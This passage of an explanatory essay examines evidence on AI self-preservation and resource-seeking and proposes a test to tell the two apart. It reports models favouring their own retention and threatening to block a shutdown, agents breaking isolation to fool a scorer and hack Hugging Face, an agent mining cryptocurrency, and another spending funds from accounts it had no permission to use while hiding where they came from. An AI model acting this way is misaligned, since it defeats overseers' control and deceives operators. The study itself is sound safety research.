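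Of all these cases, this is the clearest attempt by a model to keep running, though it didn't ask for compute or try to copy itself. But an inbox containing a secret, a deadline and the one person who can be blackmailed resembles the setup of a thriller, and the model may have continued the plot because it had read many thrillers. It is also unclear from the threat whether the model wanted to keep existing or to continue its work, since either goal would give it the same reason to stop the shutdown.

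*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 generated scenarios in which a company must choose between its current AI system and a candidate that performs slightly better, usually by less than five percentage points. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate, with identical performance figures. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which the model recommended keeping the current system in the first role but replacing it in the second.

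Thirteen of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. The highest was 78%, for a version of Grok 4 that answers without reasoning first, and the lowest was 3.5%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The bias was strongest when the candidate was only slightly better. Models in the old system's role then brought up switching costs that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but dismissed the same costs when they were the candidate.

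More reasoning reduced the bias. The rate for OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b fell from 70% at its lowest reasoning setting to 55% at the middle one and 38% at the highest. For Qwen3-30B, the rate was 77% in the ordinary version and 33% in the version trained to reason. Some of this reduction may come from models adjusting their answers to the test, because Migliarini and colleagues found that models with more time to reason sometimes recognised that they were being tested. When they told the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was being evaluated, its rate fell from 33% to 20%, while the ordinary version's rate hardly changed. The reduction is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that a more capable agent is more likely to notice the value of survival.

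The rate may also not measure self-preservation. A model could reverse its judgement because it argues for whichever system it has been told it is, without any concern for its own survival. Migliarini and colleagues partly address this by also asking models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. Models in the candidate's role usually made the same recommendations as they did as outsiders, but models in the role of the system in use often didn't, especially the most biased ones. That suggests that the threat of replacement causes most of the distortion. But the candidate always had the better average score, so a model that simply argued for the candidate would often agree with a neutral judge anyway.

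A low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement. In a version with real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by almost any rival, including some with worse scores. In every version, the models only gave advice, so none of them had the chance to keep or acquire a server.

### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The evidence on resource acquisition comes mostly from accidents. One involved ROME, the Alibaba agent mentioned earlier. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), the paper that introduces ROME, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the team's training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected an intruder or a configuration error, but the alerts kept recurring at times when an agent was using tools and running code. They concluded that the agent had opened an unauthorised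 connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics chips from training to mining. The task prompts hadn't asked for either action, and the task didn't require them.

If that account is right, ROME is the best candidate for an AI that acquired something its task didn't need. It earned money, or at least started to, using chips it already had access to, so it didn't gain compute. The account doesn't include how much it mined, where the coins went, or whether it could have spent them. The researchers call the mining an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful actions. But they don't identify any goal the money would have served, and there is no sign that the agent was trying to keep itself running.

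A later post on X, apparently from the Alibaba team, gave a more mundane explanation: the model had been asked to investigate unusually high processor use on a server, and it simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. If so, the mining was a strange way of doing the assigned task. The post also said that everything happened inside an isolated test environment, but the paper describes repeated firewall alerts, outside connections and real costs. Unless they describe different episodes, at least one account must be partly wrong.

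The agent may not have been ROME. The paper describes the incident in its section on preparing training data, and the team used other models, including Claude and a large Qwen model, to produce examples for ROME to learn from. But the paper also attributes the incident to reinforcement learning, which came later in ROME's training. The case is intriguing but too poorly documented to be strong evidence of an AI that wants resources.

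### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary examiner

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is much better documented. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research.

OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken by the permitted method. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents later took part in the attack.

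The agents were trying to get a passing score, and within hours some had worked out how to get the answers in a way the rules didn't allow. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they put enormous effort into learning how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

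This resembles Bostrom's example of the AI that has made its 32 paperclips and keeps using resources to make sure it has. The agents had a limited goal and, without knowing it, already had what they needed to reach it. Hundreds of them broke into another company because they were unsure. But they had much more doubt than the paperclip maker, and they expected the information to decide whether they passed.

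Some of them also stopped when the next step wasn't worth it. Near the end of its run, one agent decided against a further trick to influence the scorer because it estimated that the trick would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of ruining its own result. Another, which had coordinated much of the work on the scorer, seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the agents it had assigned found no connection to the benchmark's targets. An agent trying to accumulate resources would have had reason to keep that access anyway.

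The agents gained a great deal of access, including to Hugging Face's servers, some private records and a test environment run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. They used this access for research and further attacks, but they still depended on OpenAI's compute to run. The attack began to wind down early on July 12, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something external had ended their runs.

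### Volunteers

The same agents provide some of the best evidence against a general wish to survive. Several agreed to experiments that would probably end their runs, or leave them unable to complete their tasks, because the results might help the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrifice was rational. Another tried to delay for two hours before apparently going ahead.

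Most of the agents that made these sacrifices thought they were giving up little, because they were near the end of their runs or believed that the scorer would fail them whatever they did. An agent that cared only about its task would lose almost nothing by stopping then, while one that valued running for its own sake would lose its remaining time. An AI that wanted only some copy of the model to survive could also volunteer, since thousands of others were running. The sacrifices are therefore evidence against a wish to preserve one running process, but weaker evidence against other survival goals.

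These agents may not be typical. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain why they helped each other so readily. The other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators used the same model to read most of the transcripts. They found errors in its analysis and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

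There may be many more cases than those documented here. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, November 2026) reported the state's allegation, made in a lawsuit, that OpenAI had lost control of its agents at least 80 times. Even if the allegation is true, an agent can escape control without trying to preserve itself or acquire resources.

### Enough, too much and never stopping

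In a smaller incident at OpenAI, an agent took only what its task required. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* describes a GPT-5.6 Sol agent that, in June 2026, needed to pay a fee on a test network for the cryptocurrency Ethereum. OpenAI hadn't given it any funds. The agent identified 362 accounts that it could get into without permission, found one with enough test currency, spent what it needed and didn't tell OpenAI where the currency had come from. Test currency has no value elsewhere, though, so even an agent that wanted money would have had no reason to empty the other accounts.

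The clearest case of an AI taking too much compute involved an agent overspending on its assigned task. In May 2026, an agent told to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists, rented five large servers from Amazon and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. The agent spent roughly 20,000 times as much per day as a $10 server would have cost.

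Cross blames the operator's failure to set a spending limit or require approval. The agent didn't have to pay, so it had no reason to save money unless it cared about its operator's finances. If servers are free to the agent, even one with a small, finite task may take an extra one to finish slightly sooner, or because it hasn't worked out how many it needs. Someone who saw only the bill could mistake this for a desire to acquire servers.

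People can also give an AI a task that never ends. In October 2026, a research company called Trajectory Labs told agents to find the official answers to nonexistent problems, supposedly from a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. It repeatedly told them never to stop. About 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' credentials and private records. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a Russian account, says that Epoch logged 36,411 requests to a decoy in three hours. Trajectory Labs said the agents were Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this. The agents kept going long after a sensible person would have stopped, but their instructions made continuing part of the task.

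Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a criminal tool that runs on other people's AI models, so its victims pay for the inference compute. The tool's operators instructed it to look for new targets and install cryptocurrency miners for up to 100,000 steps without asking anyone. The security company Symantec captured these instructions with a decoy, which didn't carry them out. Someone who saw the miners but not the instructions could easily mistake the tool for an AI seeking unlimited resources for itself.

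AI systems have used more compute than a task needed, and one may have mined cryptocurrency for no reason connected to its task. None of these cases shows that a system kept gathering resources because it wanted them for their own sake. Most could not have shown this, because the run was due to end when the task did. The ExploitGym agents, for instance, expected to stop as soon as they submitted an answer, so nobody could observe what they would have done if they had finished the task and still had time left.

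### A test that would separate the two goals

To find out whether a system wants survival or compute, researchers could guarantee that it will keep running and then see whether it still gathers compute at a cost to itself. They would also need to vary whether it has a task left to finish, because a system with work to do may want compute for that reason alone. Assuming that extra compute would help both with the task and with staying on, there are four situations:

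| | Continued running is uncertain | Continued running is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished | A task-finisher, a survivor and an accumulator would all pay for more | A task-finisher and an accumulator would pay |
| Task finished | A survivor and an accumulator would pay | Only an accumulator would pay |

The risk attached to an extra server matters, because no guarantee is perfect and a survivor would take a risk-free server as a precaution. Suppose an AI is 99% sure that its developers will keep running it for a year. It can also rent its own server, which has a 90% chance of lasting the year, but renting it risks losing both. The extra server would raise the survivor's chance of lasting the year from 99% to 99.9%, so it should accept a risk of no more than about 0.9%. For an accumulator that counts working servers, renting would nearly double the number it expects to have, so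 it should accept a risk of up to 48%. If researchers set the risk at 5%, the survivor will decline and the accumulator will rent.

The result would be misleading if the AI didn't trust the guarantee. A survivor that was only 60% sure of its developers would accept a risk of up to 37%, so at 5% it would rent the server just as the accumulator does. A one-year promise wouldn't reassure a survivor that looks 20 years ahead, either. The AI would also have to believe the choice was real, which is difficult when models often suspect they are in a test. Researchers could make the choice real by keeping the model running as promised and charging it for the compute, for example from a budget it could otherwise spend on things it had chosen.

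DeepMind's version of the experiment, in which the shutdown comes after the task, covers half of the bottom-left situation. None of the three models did anything to prevent the shutdown once the task was finished. This is evidence that they had no wish to survive strong enough to override an instruction. But nobody offered the models compute, so the experiment couldn't detect a wish for more of it.

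Migliarini and colleagues came closer to guaranteeing continuity. When they described the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the system in use (the same model with further training), the self-preservation rate fell from 77% to 68% in the ordinary Qwen3-30B and from 33% to 17% in the reasoning version. When they called it a competitor, the rate rose by about five percentage points in each. Reassurance about continuity thus made the models somewhat less resistant to replacement, as it would for an AI that cared about a successor like itself. To turn DeepMind's experiment into the full test, researchers would have to give the models the stronger assurance that they would keep running after the last maths problem, and then put a price on a second server.
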